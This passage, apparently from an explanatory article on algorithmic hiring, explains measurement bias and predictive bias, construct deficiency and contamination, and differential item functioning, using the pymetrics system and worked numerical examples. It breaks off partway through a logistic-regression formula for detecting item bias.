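# Measurement bias and predictive bias in algorithmic hiring

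## How a hiring score is built and judged

Measurement bias and predictive bias are two kinds of systematic error in the scores that employers use to choose among job applicants. Measurement bias occurs when people with the same level of some quality, such as dependability, get systematically different scores depending on their subgroup (race, sex, age, disability, first language or another shared characteristic). Predictive bias occurs when using the same rule to predict work performance for all applicants produces systematic errors for a subgroup. Psychologists developed both ideas for conventional tests, but the ideas also apply to algorithmic hiring, in which software scores what applicants say, write or do, and employers use the scores to decide whom to interview.

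Such software is common. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report, citing earlier work, that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants by algorithm. A filter that discards every application without a required licence also counts as screening by algorithm, so the figure does not show how many employers use models that learn from data. They also report that by May 2023 a single vendor, HireVue, supplied algorithms to more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and to eight of the ten biggest US federal agencies.

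### One application, from game play to recommendation

Bommasani and colleagues studied another vendor, pymetrics, whose records for 2018 to 2022 cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They describe the system in enough detail to follow an application through it.

The employer sends the applicant to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games. The vendor built the games to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Software reduces the raw record of play to features, which are numbers such as the applicant's average reaction time or the share of rounds in which they gambled. The vendor keeps these features and reuses them if the applicant applies for another position on its platform within 330 days, so one poor session can affect applications to several employers.

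A model then combines the features into a score. The vendor has trained the model beforehand by supervised learning, showing it examples with known answers, called the ground truth, and adjusting it until its outputs come close to those answers. For each client, pymetrics labelled the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive and random profiles from its database as negative. An employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees served as positive examples.

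One simple model that can learn from such labels is logistic regression. With two features x₁ and x₂, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

and training consists of finding the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ that best reproduce the labels. Suppose that training gives b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = −0.5. An applicant with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.4 gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the exponent's bracket, and a score of about 0.65. An applicant with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.6 gets −0.14 and a score of about 0.47. Real systems use many more features, and often more complicated formulas, but the output has the same form.

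The last step is to apply a cut-off, which in the pymetrics data is 0.5. Applicants who score above it are marked "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend", so the first applicant above would pass and the second would not. Some clients preferred finer grades, such as fifths. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

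Given these labels, a score of 0.65 means that the applicant's play looks more like that of the chosen employees than like that of a random person in the database. The labels do not record how well anyone worked, and the negative examples are not people who tried the job and failed. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether the game features predict performance, so their data show how the system sorted people but not whether it sorted them well.

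Other tools follow the same steps with different data. Software can extract job titles and years of experience from a résumé, or convert its text into the numbers a language model uses to represent it. A recorded interview provides a transcript and sometimes measurements of voice and facial movement. The ground truth is also a measurement and can be wrong, whether it is human raters' scores for earlier answers, a supervisor's appraisals, sales figures, or a record of who left within a year.

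### How a conventional test differs

A conventional hiring test usually starts with a job analysis, as the industrial psychologist Nancy Tippins explained in *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, a 2023 statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The analysis breaks the job into tasks and identifies the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics that a new employee needs to perform them. Test developers then choose or write measures of those characteristics. A dependability questionnaire, for example, might contain twenty statements such as "I finish work by the agreed date", and anyone can read them and question whether each one belongs there. Each statement has five possible answers, and the score is the sum of the points for the answers chosen.

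That check is hard to carry out on a model with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Tippins pointed out that developers often did not design those inputs to measure any particular skill or ability, and that there may be too many for experts to judge how each relates to the job. The difference from earlier hiring tests is one of degree, since employers were using statistical keys to score questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds long before machine learning, and pymetrics did start from named traits. But its classifier combines the traits into one number, which does not measure altruism or planning.

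### Construct, reliability, validity and criterion

Psychologists use the word construct for a quality that an assessment's designers want to measure and that nobody can observe directly, such as dependability or verbal reasoning. The observed score is the number that the assessment actually produces. Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, splits the observed score X into two parts:

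X = T + E

The true score, T, is the average a person would get over many repetitions of the assessment. E is random error, such as the effect of a lucky guess or a noisy room. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores, X, that comes from true scores, or Var(T)/Var(X). If true scores have a variance of 80 and errors a variance of 20, reliability is 80/100, or 0.8.

The name "true score" is misleading because T can differ from the construct. A bathroom scale that always adds three kilograms is consistent but wrong. Similarly, a speech model that marks down a certain accent at every attempt can be highly reliable. Reliability concerns the consistency of a person's scores across sessions, which deterministic software does not guarantee. The pymetrics models always gave the same score to the same features, but a person who plays the games twice may produce different features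 each time.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study work, defines validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test ..." for their proposed uses (quoted in Tippins). On this definition, a test is valid only for particular interpretations and uses. A typing test may support the conclusion that someone types quickly but not that they will stay for two years.

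When a score is meant to predict work outcomes, part of the evidence comes from comparing scores with a criterion. A criterion is the outcome of interest, such as job performance, together with its measure, such as a supervisor's rating. The traditional summary is the correlation between the two. Unreliable scores limit that correlation. Under the classical model, it cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.64 cannot correlate above 0.80 with any outcome. Machine-learning developers often report average prediction error instead, and Tippins noted that psychologists still need an agreed way to compare such figures with correlations.

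The evidence also has to come from people similar to the applicants. A model trained on current employees may work for only a limited group of applicants if the applicants differ from those employees. Some vendors can update a model whenever new data arrive, so different algorithms may score two applicants for the same job, and each algorithm needs its own evidence.

These terms distinguish measuring a named quality from predicting an outcome. A vendor that says its software measures communication skill from a video needs evidence that the score follows that skill. A developer predicting an outcome, such as resignation within a year, need not name any quality. Evidence that a model does one of these jobs does not show that it does the other. In Tippins's example, a study that relates one measure of customer service to another shows that the two agree, but not that either predicts performance.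 She gave a similar warning about algorithms that identify applicants who resemble a group of "good" employees. Employers should not treat such scores as predictions of performance without further evidence.

To test a hiring score for measurement bias, researchers compare people with the same level of a construct, so they need to know which construct the score is meant to measure. Testing for predictive bias requires a record of later outcomes to compare with the score's predictions. If a score only rates applicants' likeness to current staff, a researcher has to decide what it is supposed to represent before testing it for measurement bias, or follow the people who were hired and see how they do to test it for predictive bias.

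### Why a group difference is not the same as bias

Suppose a transcription company gives all applicants the same typing test. One subgroup averages 60 correct words a minute and another averages 50, because more people in the first subgroup took typing courses. If people who can type 55 correct words a minute score close to 55 in either subgroup, the test accurately measures a real difference in skill. But if the company's keyboards had a layout that only the first subgroup knew, some or all of the gap could come from the keyboards. Because the gap would look the same in both cases, the company could distinguish them only by comparing the scores of people from each subgroup who have equal typing skill.

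The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an association of testing specialists, made the general argument in *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), during a dispute over admissions tests at the University of California. NCME argued that differences in schooling and income exist, and that criticising a test for reflecting them is like blaming a thermometer for global warming. This comparison assumes that the test measures accurately, which a study of bias has to establish. Under the more cautious testing standards that NCME quoted, group differences "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias" but do not by themselves prove bias.

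### The professional documents

Those standards are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and NCME. They cover educational, psychological and workplace tests, and the three organisations have offered them free since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. US courts have recognised them as an authoritative source on testing practice, but they are not law.

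SIOP's companion for employment, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (fifth edition, 2018), follows the 2014 *Standards*. The APA's governing council approved this edition in August 2018 as an official APA statement. The *Principles* are not law either, but the California State Personnel Board, writing about an older edition, noted that judges had cited them as a source of technical information and deferred to them in employment cases.

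SIOP (2022) states that the *Principles* apply to every selection procedure, including games and software that evaluates voices or faces. It set five minimum requirements for assessments that use AI: fair and unbiased scores, content that clearly relates to the job, accurate prediction of performance or another relevant outcome, consistent scores when a person retakes the assessment, and documentation that an auditor can check. SIOP's longer supplement, *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments* (2023), explains how existing professional requirements apply to these tools. The supplement is guidance for practitioners and has no legal force of its own.

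By late 2026 neither the *Standards* nor the *Principles* had a newer edition, but a revision of the *Standards* was under way. The three sponsors announced the revision committee in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a joint session on the revised foundations for April 10, and AERA held another to collect reactions to major changes in the applied chapters, including the one on workplace testing. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, report that the testing specialists they surveyed wanted the new edition to address machine learning and automation. Until it appears, people who judge a trained model by the *Standards* are using the 2014 edition.

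### Four meanings of fairness

SIOP's *Principles* treats bias as a statistical concept that researchers can test for with data. It treats fairness as a social concept whose meaning depends on what people consider fair, so it offers no single definition. Tippins summarised the four meanings of fairness it discusses.

Equal outcomes means equal pass rates or equal average scores across subgroups. Testing professionals reject this as a definition of fairness because a procedure can meet it without measuring ability accurately, though SIOP advises them to investigate the causes of unequal outcomes. A lottery, for example, gives every subgroup the same expected pass rate but measures nothing, and a test that understates one subgroup's ability can produce equal averages if that subgroup is more able. Unequal selection rates still matter in US discrimination law, which has its own rules for them.

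Equitable treatment concerns the conditions of testing, such as access to practice materials, chances to retake the test, and reasonable accommodations for disability. Online assessment has added new problems. A slow connection or an old phone can lower a candidate's score on a game that rewards quick responses, though it may not affect an untimed personality questionnaire.

Equal access to constructs means that all applicants can show how much of the relevant quality they have, without being helped or hindered by characteristics that don't matter for the job. Tippins's example is a video interview whose software evaluates facial features and voice as well as the content of the answers. An applicant with a disability that affects speech or facial movement may have the skill but be unable to show it in a way that earns a high score. The employer would have to show that face and voice matter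 for the job.

A hiring score is free from bias when it has no systematic errors that produce differences between subgroups. This covers both measurement bias and predictive bias. In a leadership test, for instance, a question about leading a sports team might disadvantage women. Reviewers can find such a question by reading the test, but this may not be feasible when an algorithm uses hundreds of variables. Tippins told the Commission that researchers had not widely studied how to evaluate bias in complex algorithms.

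The *Standards* divide the subject a little differently. According to *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025), a chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement*, their general views of fairness include equitable treatment, absence of measurement bias, access to the construct, and the validity of score interpretations for the individual. A test with no average error for any subgroup can therefore still be unfair to an applicant if the employer's interpretation of the score is wrong for that person.

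## Construct deficiency and construct contamination

A measure has construct deficiency if it misses part of what it should capture, and construct contamination if it is affected by things it should not capture. Suppose an employer uses software to judge how well applicants deal with customers by scoring their recorded interview answers. The score is deficient if it depends only on the applicants' words, because dealing with customers also involves listening. It is also contaminated if it drops when a microphone crackles.

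The *Standards* uses a second pair of names for the same faults. The opening chapter of the 2014 edition, *Validity*, suggests considering "whether a test measures less or more than its proposed construct". Measuring less is construct underrepresentation, or construct deficiency. Measuring more is construct-irrelevant variance, or construct contamination. For example, a general test of anxiety is deficient if it covers only physical reactions and ignores thoughts and emotions, and contaminated if some people tend to play down their anxiety when they answer. The *Standards* adds that nearly all tests leave out something that some users want and include something that others object to. The useful questions are therefore how large each fault is and whom it affects.

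### From criterion bias to test scores

The distinction goes back to work on the criteria that psychologists use to check tests. In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but had given little systematic thought to how they constructed the criteria.

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text, lists four kinds of criterion bias adapted from their article. Deficiency means leaving relevant elements out of the criterion, and contamination means letting extraneous ones in. Scale unit bias means the steps on the scale are unequal. For example, a rise from 2 to 3 in a supervisor's rating might stand for a bigger improvement than a rise from 4 to 5. Distortion means combining the elements with the wrong weights. None of the four refers to subgroups. In this older usage, a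 criterion is biased if it departs from what it should represent, even if equally for everyone.

The teaching text illustrates contamination with a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more highly. The test will seem to predict performance better than it does.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described the corresponding faults in tests as two major threats to the conclusions people draw from scores. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, it is too broad, and scores also reflect other qualities or the method of testing, such as a person's readiness to guess. He thought both threats were present in every assessment.

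Messick divided contamination into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. Irrelevant difficulty makes a task harder for some people for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading. Irrelevant easiness makes a task easier for such reasons, as when a musician asked to play at sight already knows the piece, or a multiple-choice question contains a clue to its answer. In hiring, an applicant who has spent years playing phone games may find a game-based assessment irrelevantly easy.

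Authors disagree about whether random error is a form of contamination. *Evaluating Criterion*, a chapter of a university textbook, includes it. SIOP's *Principles* restricts the term to systematic variance, and Messick similarly wrote of "excess reliable variance". The narrower usage is more helpful here because random and systematic errors have different remedies. Averaging several attempts reduces random error but does not remove an error that recurs at every attempt.

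In classical test theory, contamination that recurs at every attempt is part of the true score, so a contaminated assessment can still be highly reliable. If an applicant's recording quality varies randomly between sessions, much of its effect on that person's score is random error. But a subgroup with worse equipment on average will still score lower on average, because the difference in equipment remains after the random variation cancels out across many people.

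Deficiency is harder to notice than contamination because the score doesn't show what is missing. According to the same textbook chapter, deficiency includes parts of performance that the researchers never thought of and parts they knowingly left out. Deficiency matters little if the missing parts are unimportant.

### The construct or the job

Judging whether a score is deficient or contaminated requires a standard for what it should capture. Messick used the construct that people take the score to represent. SIOP's 2023 supplement on AI-based assessments uses the job, so a score is deficient if it misses something the job requires and contaminated if it reflects something the job does not require.

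The two standards often agree, but Messick's example of excessive reading shows how they can differ. A test of electrical knowledge for repair technicians might be written in long, difficult sentences. Poor readers and people with limited English would then score lower than they should for what they know. If people interpret the score as a measure of electrical knowledge, the reading demand is contamination, whatever the job involves. But if technicians spend much of the day reading manuals, reading skill is relevant to the job, and the same demand is not contamination by SIOP's standard. Messick accepted this for an employer who only wants to predict a criterion that requires reading. The employer would still be wrong to tell a rejected applicant, based on that score, that they know too little about electricity.

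An employment test should require no more reading than the job does. *Validity*, by the sponsors of the *Standards*, gives the example of a test that uses more complex vocabulary than the work needs, which may contaminate the scores of people still learning English.

A measure can also be deficient by one standard but not by another. A quiz that measures electrical knowledge perfectly is still deficient as a measure of suitability for a technician's job if technicians also have to be patient with customers.

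Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious", especially for broad constructs. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had defined to include both knowledge and communication. A vendor could defend almost any feature by redefining the construct in this way. Vocal pitch has no obvious place in a measure of product knowledge, but the vendor might rename the construct "professional presence" and declare pitch a part of it. On Messick's account, the vendor would still need evidence and arguments that the feature belongs to the construct and is not simply a rival explanation for the scores.

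For a model that produces one number without naming any quality, like the pymetrics classifier, only the job is available as a standard.

### When a fault affects one subgroup more than another

Deficiency produces errors that differ by subgroup only when the subgroups differ on the omitted part among people who are equal on the part that the score captures. Suppose knowledge and patience have a correlation of 0.5 in each subgroup, and both have a standard deviation of 1. One subgroup averages 0.4 lower on knowledge and 0.2 lower on patience. Given the correlation, people who are 0.4 lower on knowledge are expected to be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 lower on patience. Among people with equal knowledge, the two subgroups are therefore equally patient on average, and a score that ignores patience does not put either at a disadvantage relative to the other.

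Contamination produces such errors in two situations. The subgroups may differ on the irrelevant characteristic, for instance if one has worse microphones. Or the characteristic may be equally common in both but affect their scores differently. For example, background noise might be the same in everyone's recordings but cause a speech recogniser to make more errors when the speaker has an unfamiliar accent. If two equally skilled subgroups both average 1 unit of noise, and each unit lowers scores by 0.1 points in one and 0.3 in the other, their average scores will differ by 0.2 points.

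If none of these conditions holds, the fault makes the score less accurate for everyone and favours neither subgroup.

Subgroups can also differ on the construct itself, as in the earlier typing example. In *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017) call such a real difference "impact", a different sense of the word from the legal one in "adverse impact". They quote Terry Ackerman's definition of impact as a difference in test performance caused by a difference in "a valid skill". Differences in what Ackerman's successors call nuisance abilities are instead a source of bias. Sometimes a developer should hope for a gap, because an English test that showed no difference between native speakers and beginners would be a poor test of English.

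Wu and colleagues point out that test motivation can also differ between groups and distort a comparison of their mathematical ability. Messick thought that a group's low average was a matter for social policy if the scores described people accurately. If the low average came from deficiency or contamination, he considered it a measurement problem that the people responsible for the test should investigate.

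### A worked example of deficiency

Suppose a company hires technicians to help customers by phone. Performance depends equally on technical knowledge (A) and patience (B):

Performance = 0.5A + 0.5B

Within each of two equal-sized groups of applicants, knowledge and patience are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. Group 1 averages zero on both. Group 2 averages 0.4 lower on knowledge and 0.4 higher on patience, so its average performance is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, the same as group 1's.

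The company's quiz measures A perfectly but does not measure B. Group 2 therefore averages 0.4 points below group 1 on a score meant to identify good technicians, although the groups are equally good at the job.

To see what this does to predictions, imagine that the company hires everyone for a trial and records how they perform. It then fits a regression line, the straight line that predicts performance from the score with the smallest average squared error. The slope of that line is

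slope = Cov(score, performance) / Var(score)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within either group, the covariance of A with 0.5A + 0.5B is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the variance of the score is 1.

Combining the groups changes the variance. The overall average score is −0.2, and each group's average lies 0.2 away from it, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance. The covariance stays at 0.5 because the groups have the same average performance. The slope of the common line is thus 0.5 / 1.04 ≈ 0.481. A regression line always passes through the overall averages, here a score of −0.2 and a performance of 0, so the equation is

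Predicted performance = 0.481 × (score + 0.2)

Putting each group's average score into the equation gives the following results.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge (A) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Average patience (B) | 0 | +0.4 |
| Average performance | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0 | −0.4 |
| Average predicted performance | +0.096 | −0.096 |
| Prediction minus performance | +0.096 | −0.096 |

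The common line underpredicts group 2 by about 0.10 and overpredicts group 1 by the same amount. Since performance has a standard deviation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71, each error is about 14% of a standard deviation.

A shorter calculation gives the same figure. Multiplying the score gap of 0.4 by the line's slope gives a predicted performance gap of 0.481 × 0.4 ≈ 0.192. The real gap is zero and the groups are the same size, so each group's average prediction is off by half of 0.192.

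Among applicants who score exactly 0, those in group 1 perform at 0 on average and those in group 2 at 0.2, because they are more patient. The common line predicts 0.096 for all of them, which is too high for group 1 and too low for group 2. If the company interviewed the half of all applicants with the highest scores, it would interview 58% of group 1 and 42% of group 2, whereas the half who would perform best includes 50% of each group.

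If the groups are instead equally patient and nothing else changes, Group 2's real performance is 0.2 lower than Group 1's. The covariance rises to 0.52, the slope becomes exactly 0.5, and the line correctly predicts a gap of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The quiz is as deficient as before, and its correlation with performance within each group is still only 0.71, but the average prediction is correct for both groups.

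Even then, accurate average predictions do not make the pass rates match those that selecting on job performance would produce. The groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations on the quiz but by about 0.28 in job performance. Selecting the top half by quiz score would admit 42% of group 2, compared with 44% if the company could select on performance itself.

Partly measuring patience may help less than one would expect. If the company hiring from the original groups replaces the quiz with a score of 0.8A + 0.2B, the score omits nothing, so its fault is now distortion in Brogden and Taylor's sense. Group 2's average score is 0.24 lower, the slope is about 0.72, and the line still underpredicts group 2 by 0.086. Giving patience a fifth of the weight, when it should get half, removes only about a tenth of the error.

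### A worked example of contamination

In the next example nothing relevant is missing. Performance equals a single skill, A, on which both groups average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The company scores video interviews with software that responds to the skill and also to recording quality, Z:

Score = A + 0.4Z

Z is independent of A and has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Its mean is 0 in group 1 and −0.5 in group 2, perhaps because group 2's members have older phones. This lowers group 2's average score by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

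Within each group, the variance of the score is 1 + 0.4² = 1.16. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average of −0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 and brings the total variance to 1.17. The covariance of the score with performance is 1, since A is the only thing they share and the groups perform equally. The slope is 1 / 1.17 ≈ 0.855, and the common line is

Predicted performance = 0.855 × (score + 0.1)

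The line predicts 0.0855 at group 1's average score of 0 and −0.0855 at group 2's average score of −0.2. Both groups' actual average is 0, so the line overpredicts group 1 by about 0.09 and underpredicts group 2 by the same amount. Selecting the top half by score would admit 54% of group 1 and 46% of group 2.

The error is almost as large as in the deficiency example, even though this score correlates 0.93 with performance within each group, compared with 0.71 for the quiz. A high correlation within groups therefore does not rule out a noticeable error between groups.

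If both groups had equally good recordings, the gap and the average errors would disappear. The correlation would still be 0.93 instead of 1, and people with poor recordings would still lose points, but those people would come equally from both groups.

Suppose instead that recording quality averages zero in both groups but affects one group's scores more. Group 1's score is A + 0.4Z and group 2's is A + 1.0Z. Average scores are equal, and the common line makes no average error for either group. But group 2's scores contain much more contamination, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill. Among people who score 2, those in group 1 perform at 1.72 on average and those in group 2 at 1.00. The common line, with a slope of 0.63, predicts 1.27 for all of them. In group 2, it overpredicts the performance of high scorers and underpredicts that of low scorers, which a check of average errors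 alone would miss.

### An irrelevant feature that predicts performance

Contamination can arise in machine-learning models because they pick up features that help to reproduce the labels, even when those features are not part of any quality the employer had in mind. It seems easy to condemn when the feature has nothing to do with the work.

If the job in the last example is remote, a poor connection spoils calls with customers as well as interviews. Suppose the connection matters exactly as much on the job as in the interview, so that performance is also A + 0.4Z. The score then predicts performance perfectly in both groups. It is still as contaminated a measure of skill as before, because people in group 2 score 0.2 lower on average than equally skilled people in group 1. Messick's standard and the job standard again lead to different conclusions, and both are correct because they apply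 to different uses of the score.

The job standard depends on conditions that an employer may be able to change. If the company gave every new technician a good headset and connection, performance would depend on skill alone, and the score would again underpredict group 2 by 0.09. If the equipment removed only half the effect, so that performance was A + 0.2Z, the underprediction would be about 0.04. A validation study done before the change would not reveal either error.

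Other features predict performance only because they go along with something that the score has missed. In the deficiency example, imagine that the company adds volunteering, as listed on applicants' résumés, to its quiz. Volunteering does not make anyone better at the job, but within each group it has a correlation of 0.5 with patience. Its standard deviation is 1 and it is unrelated to technical knowledge. The best weights within each group are then

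Score = 0.5A + 0.25 × volunteering

where 0.25 is the weight of patience in performance, 0.5, multiplied by the correlation. The score's correlation with performance within each group rises from 0.71 to 0.79, which most developers would consider a good improvement.

The new feature's effect on group 2 depends on how much its members volunteer. If they average 0.2 higher than group 1, as their greater patience would suggest, the underprediction falls from 0.096 to about 0.07, so the irrelevant feature partly repairs the deficiency. If they instead average 0.3 lower, perhaps because fewer of them can afford to work unpaid, their average score is 0.275 below group 1's and the underprediction grows to 0.13. In this second case, the feature increases the bias between the groups even though it makes the score more accurate within each group.

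*Validity*, by the sponsors of the *Standards*, says that a developer can support the claim that a test predicts a criterion without showing that it samples any particular content. But a strong relationship with the criterion is ordinarily not enough to justify using an employment test. The employer should also consider whether the criterion is meaningful, whether the materials suit the full range of applicants, and whether the evidence holds across groups. The volunteering score could pass the usual test of predictive accuracy even if the evidence for it does not hold across groups.

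### Two faults that cancel out

Return once more to the phone technicians, with group 2 lower on knowledge and higher on patience. The company replaces the quiz with spoken questions, and its software captures knowledge but also rewards long answers:

Score = A + 0.8 × length

Length has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and is unrelated to knowledge, patience or performance. Group 2's answers are 0.5 longer on average. This adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the group's average score, which exactly offsets what it loses on knowledge.

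The score is deficient because it ignores patience, and contaminated because it rewards length. The groups have equal average scores and equal average performance, and the common line has no average error for either group. But within each group, the correlation with performance is 0.55, down from 0.71, even though the tool looks better than the quiz when only the averages are compared. Knowledgeable applicants who answer briefly lose out in both groups. If the company interprets the score as technical knowledge, the score now favours group 2, whose members score 0.4 higher than equally knowledgeable people in group 1.

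The balance also may not last, because people in group 1 may start giving long answers once they learn that such answers do well. If the difference in length disappears, group 2's average score falls 0.4 behind again and the common line underpredicts group 2 by about 0.06, even though neither the software nor anyone's ability has changed.

Test users have sometimes created such an offset deliberately. Messick regarded adjustments to minority groups' scores as a deliberate use of construct-irrelevant variance to achieve a social goal, and wanted psychologists to distinguish them from valid measurement of the construct. One such adjustment is within-group norming, which ranks people only against members of their own group. An adjustment that contaminates a measure can make its predictions better or worse. In the quiz example, adding 0.4 points to the score of everyone in group 2 would make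 the quiz a contaminated measure of technical knowledge, but it would also remove the average prediction error for both groups, because the quiz happens to understate group 2's future performance by that amount.

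## Measurement bias: unequal scores for equal ability

Measurement bias is a flaw in how a score represents the construct it is meant to measure, regardless of how the employer uses the score. SIOP's *Principles* describes it as irrelevant variance that systematically raises or lowers the scores of particular groups. An earlier edition of the *Standards*, quoted in Warne (2014), defined bias more broadly, as arising when "deficiencies in a test itself or the manner in which it is used" gave scores different meanings for different groups. The 2014 edition keeps the idea that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, as the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* explains.

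Under this definition, contamination that affects subgroups unequally is measurement bias, but deficiency may not be. For example, the technicians' quiz doesn't measure patience, but it has no measurement bias as a measure of technical knowledge.

If the company relabels the same score "suitability for the job", the quiz now has measurement bias, even though its questions haven't changed. Among equally suitable applicants, those in group 2 know less but are more patient, so they score 0.4 lower on average.

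### The formal condition

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, write the absence of measurement bias as

p(X | θ, g) = p(X | θ)

Here X is the score, θ (theta) is the person's level of the construct, g is the subgroup, and the vertical bar means "given". Among people with the same level of the construct, the distribution of scores must be the same in every subgroup. Mellenbergh (1989) and Meredith (1993) had formulated the same condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance. If it holds, two people with equal ability have the same chance of passing any cut-off, whatever their subgroups. The machine-learning condition of separation looks similar but uses a recorded outcome in place of θ.

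In the simplest model, the score rises with the construct in a straight line:

X = τ + λθ + ε

The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score of someone at θ = 0, the slope λ (lambda) is the number of points each unit of the construct adds, and ε (epsilon) is error. If the errors are normally distributed, measurement invariance requires the subgroups to have the same intercept, slope and error variance. A real total score has a minimum and a maximum, so the line is an approximation. Borsboom and colleagues consider it reasonable when a test has many items well spread in difficulty.

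The earlier interview software had unequal intercepts, because group 2's poorer recordings lowered its expected score by 0.2 at every level of skill.

Unequal error variances are easier to overlook. In the version of that example where recording quality is equal on average, its weight is 0.4 in group 1 and 1.0 in group 2. The condition fails because group 2's scores are more spread out at every level of skill. With a cut-off of 1, an applicant whose skill is 1.5 passes 89% of the time in group 1 and 69% in group 2, while an applicant whose skill is 0.5 passes 11% of the time in group 1 and 31% in group 2. The software therefore rejects skilled applicants more often in group 2 than in group 1, and also accepts less skilled ones more often.

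### Bias that reverses along the scale

When slopes are unequal, the direction of the bias depends on the person's level of the construct. In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, Tay, Woo and colleagues call bias compensatory if the two subgroups' lines cross, because the advantage at one end of the scale can offset the disadvantage at the other. They call it non-compensatory if one subgroup scores higher at every level.

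Suppose a planning test gives expected scores of 50 + 10θ in group 1 and 50 + 6θ in group 2, where θ is planning ability. In both groups, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Planning ability (θ) | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Group 2 minus group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 35 | 41 | +6 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| +1.5 | 65 | 59 | −6 |

Both groups average 50, so comparing their averages does not reveal the bias. But ignoring random error, the standard deviation of scores is 10 in group 1 and 6 in group 2. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, it interviews about 16% of group 1 and 5% of group 2, although the groups are equally good at planning.

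The equal averages also depend on who applies. At each level of θ, group 2 scores 4θ below group 1, so the difference between the averages is the mean of 4θ over the applicants, which is 0 when θ averages 0 in both groups. If the next advertisement attracts stronger applicants, with an average θ of 1 in both groups, group 2 will average 4 points less than group 1 on the same test. More generally, Tay and colleagues say that differences in means or variances can be evidence of measurement bias but do not define it.

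### Comparing matched people item by item

The formula contains θ, which nobody can observe. The usual workaround is to examine one question, or item, at a time and estimate each person's level from the rest of the test. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people with the same level of the construct but from different subgroups have different chances of giving a particular answer.

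Suppose 900 applicants for call-centre work take a 30-item numeracy test. One item asks for a percentage, framed as a baseball batting average. The 500 applicants in group 1 grew up with baseball, and the 400 in group 2 did not. An analyst sorts all the applicants into bands by total score and counts the right and wrong answers to this item in each band. This invented example uses three bands, though analysts often use narrower ones.

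| Total score | Group 1 right | Group 1 wrong | Group 2 right | Group 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 150 |
| 11–20 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 21–30 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Overall, 64% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 2 answer correctly. Part of the gap exists because half of group 2 is in the lowest band, compared with a fifth of group 1. But group 1 also does better within each band: 40% against 25% in the lowest, 60% against 43% in the middle and 80% against 67% in the highest.

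The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a widely used method for such tables, combines the bands into one figure. The odds of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the lowest band they are 40/60 in group 1 and 50/150 in group 2, so group 1's odds are twice as high. The pooled odds ratio is

Σ(R₁W₂/N) / Σ(W₁R₂/N)

where R and W are the numbers right and wrong in each group, N is the number of people in the band, and Σ means the sum over bands. This gives (20.0 + 28.2 + 12.3) / (10.0 + 14.1 + 6.2), or 2.0. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. If the groups really had equal odds within the bands, chance would produce a result this far from 1 in fewer than one sample in 100,000.

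On another item, 30% of applicants in the lowest band answer correctly, 50% in the middle and 80% in the highest, in both groups. Overall, 58% of group 1 and 44.5% of group 2 answer correctly. The item has no DIF despite this gap of 13.5 percentage points, because applicants with similar totals do equally well in both groups.

A pooled ratio can miss DIF that reverses. If group 1 had twice group 2's odds among low scorers and half among high scorers, the two could average out to about 1. Logistic regression, the other standard method that Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, sets beside Mantel-Haenszel, can detect this:

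log odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁T + b₂G + b₃TG

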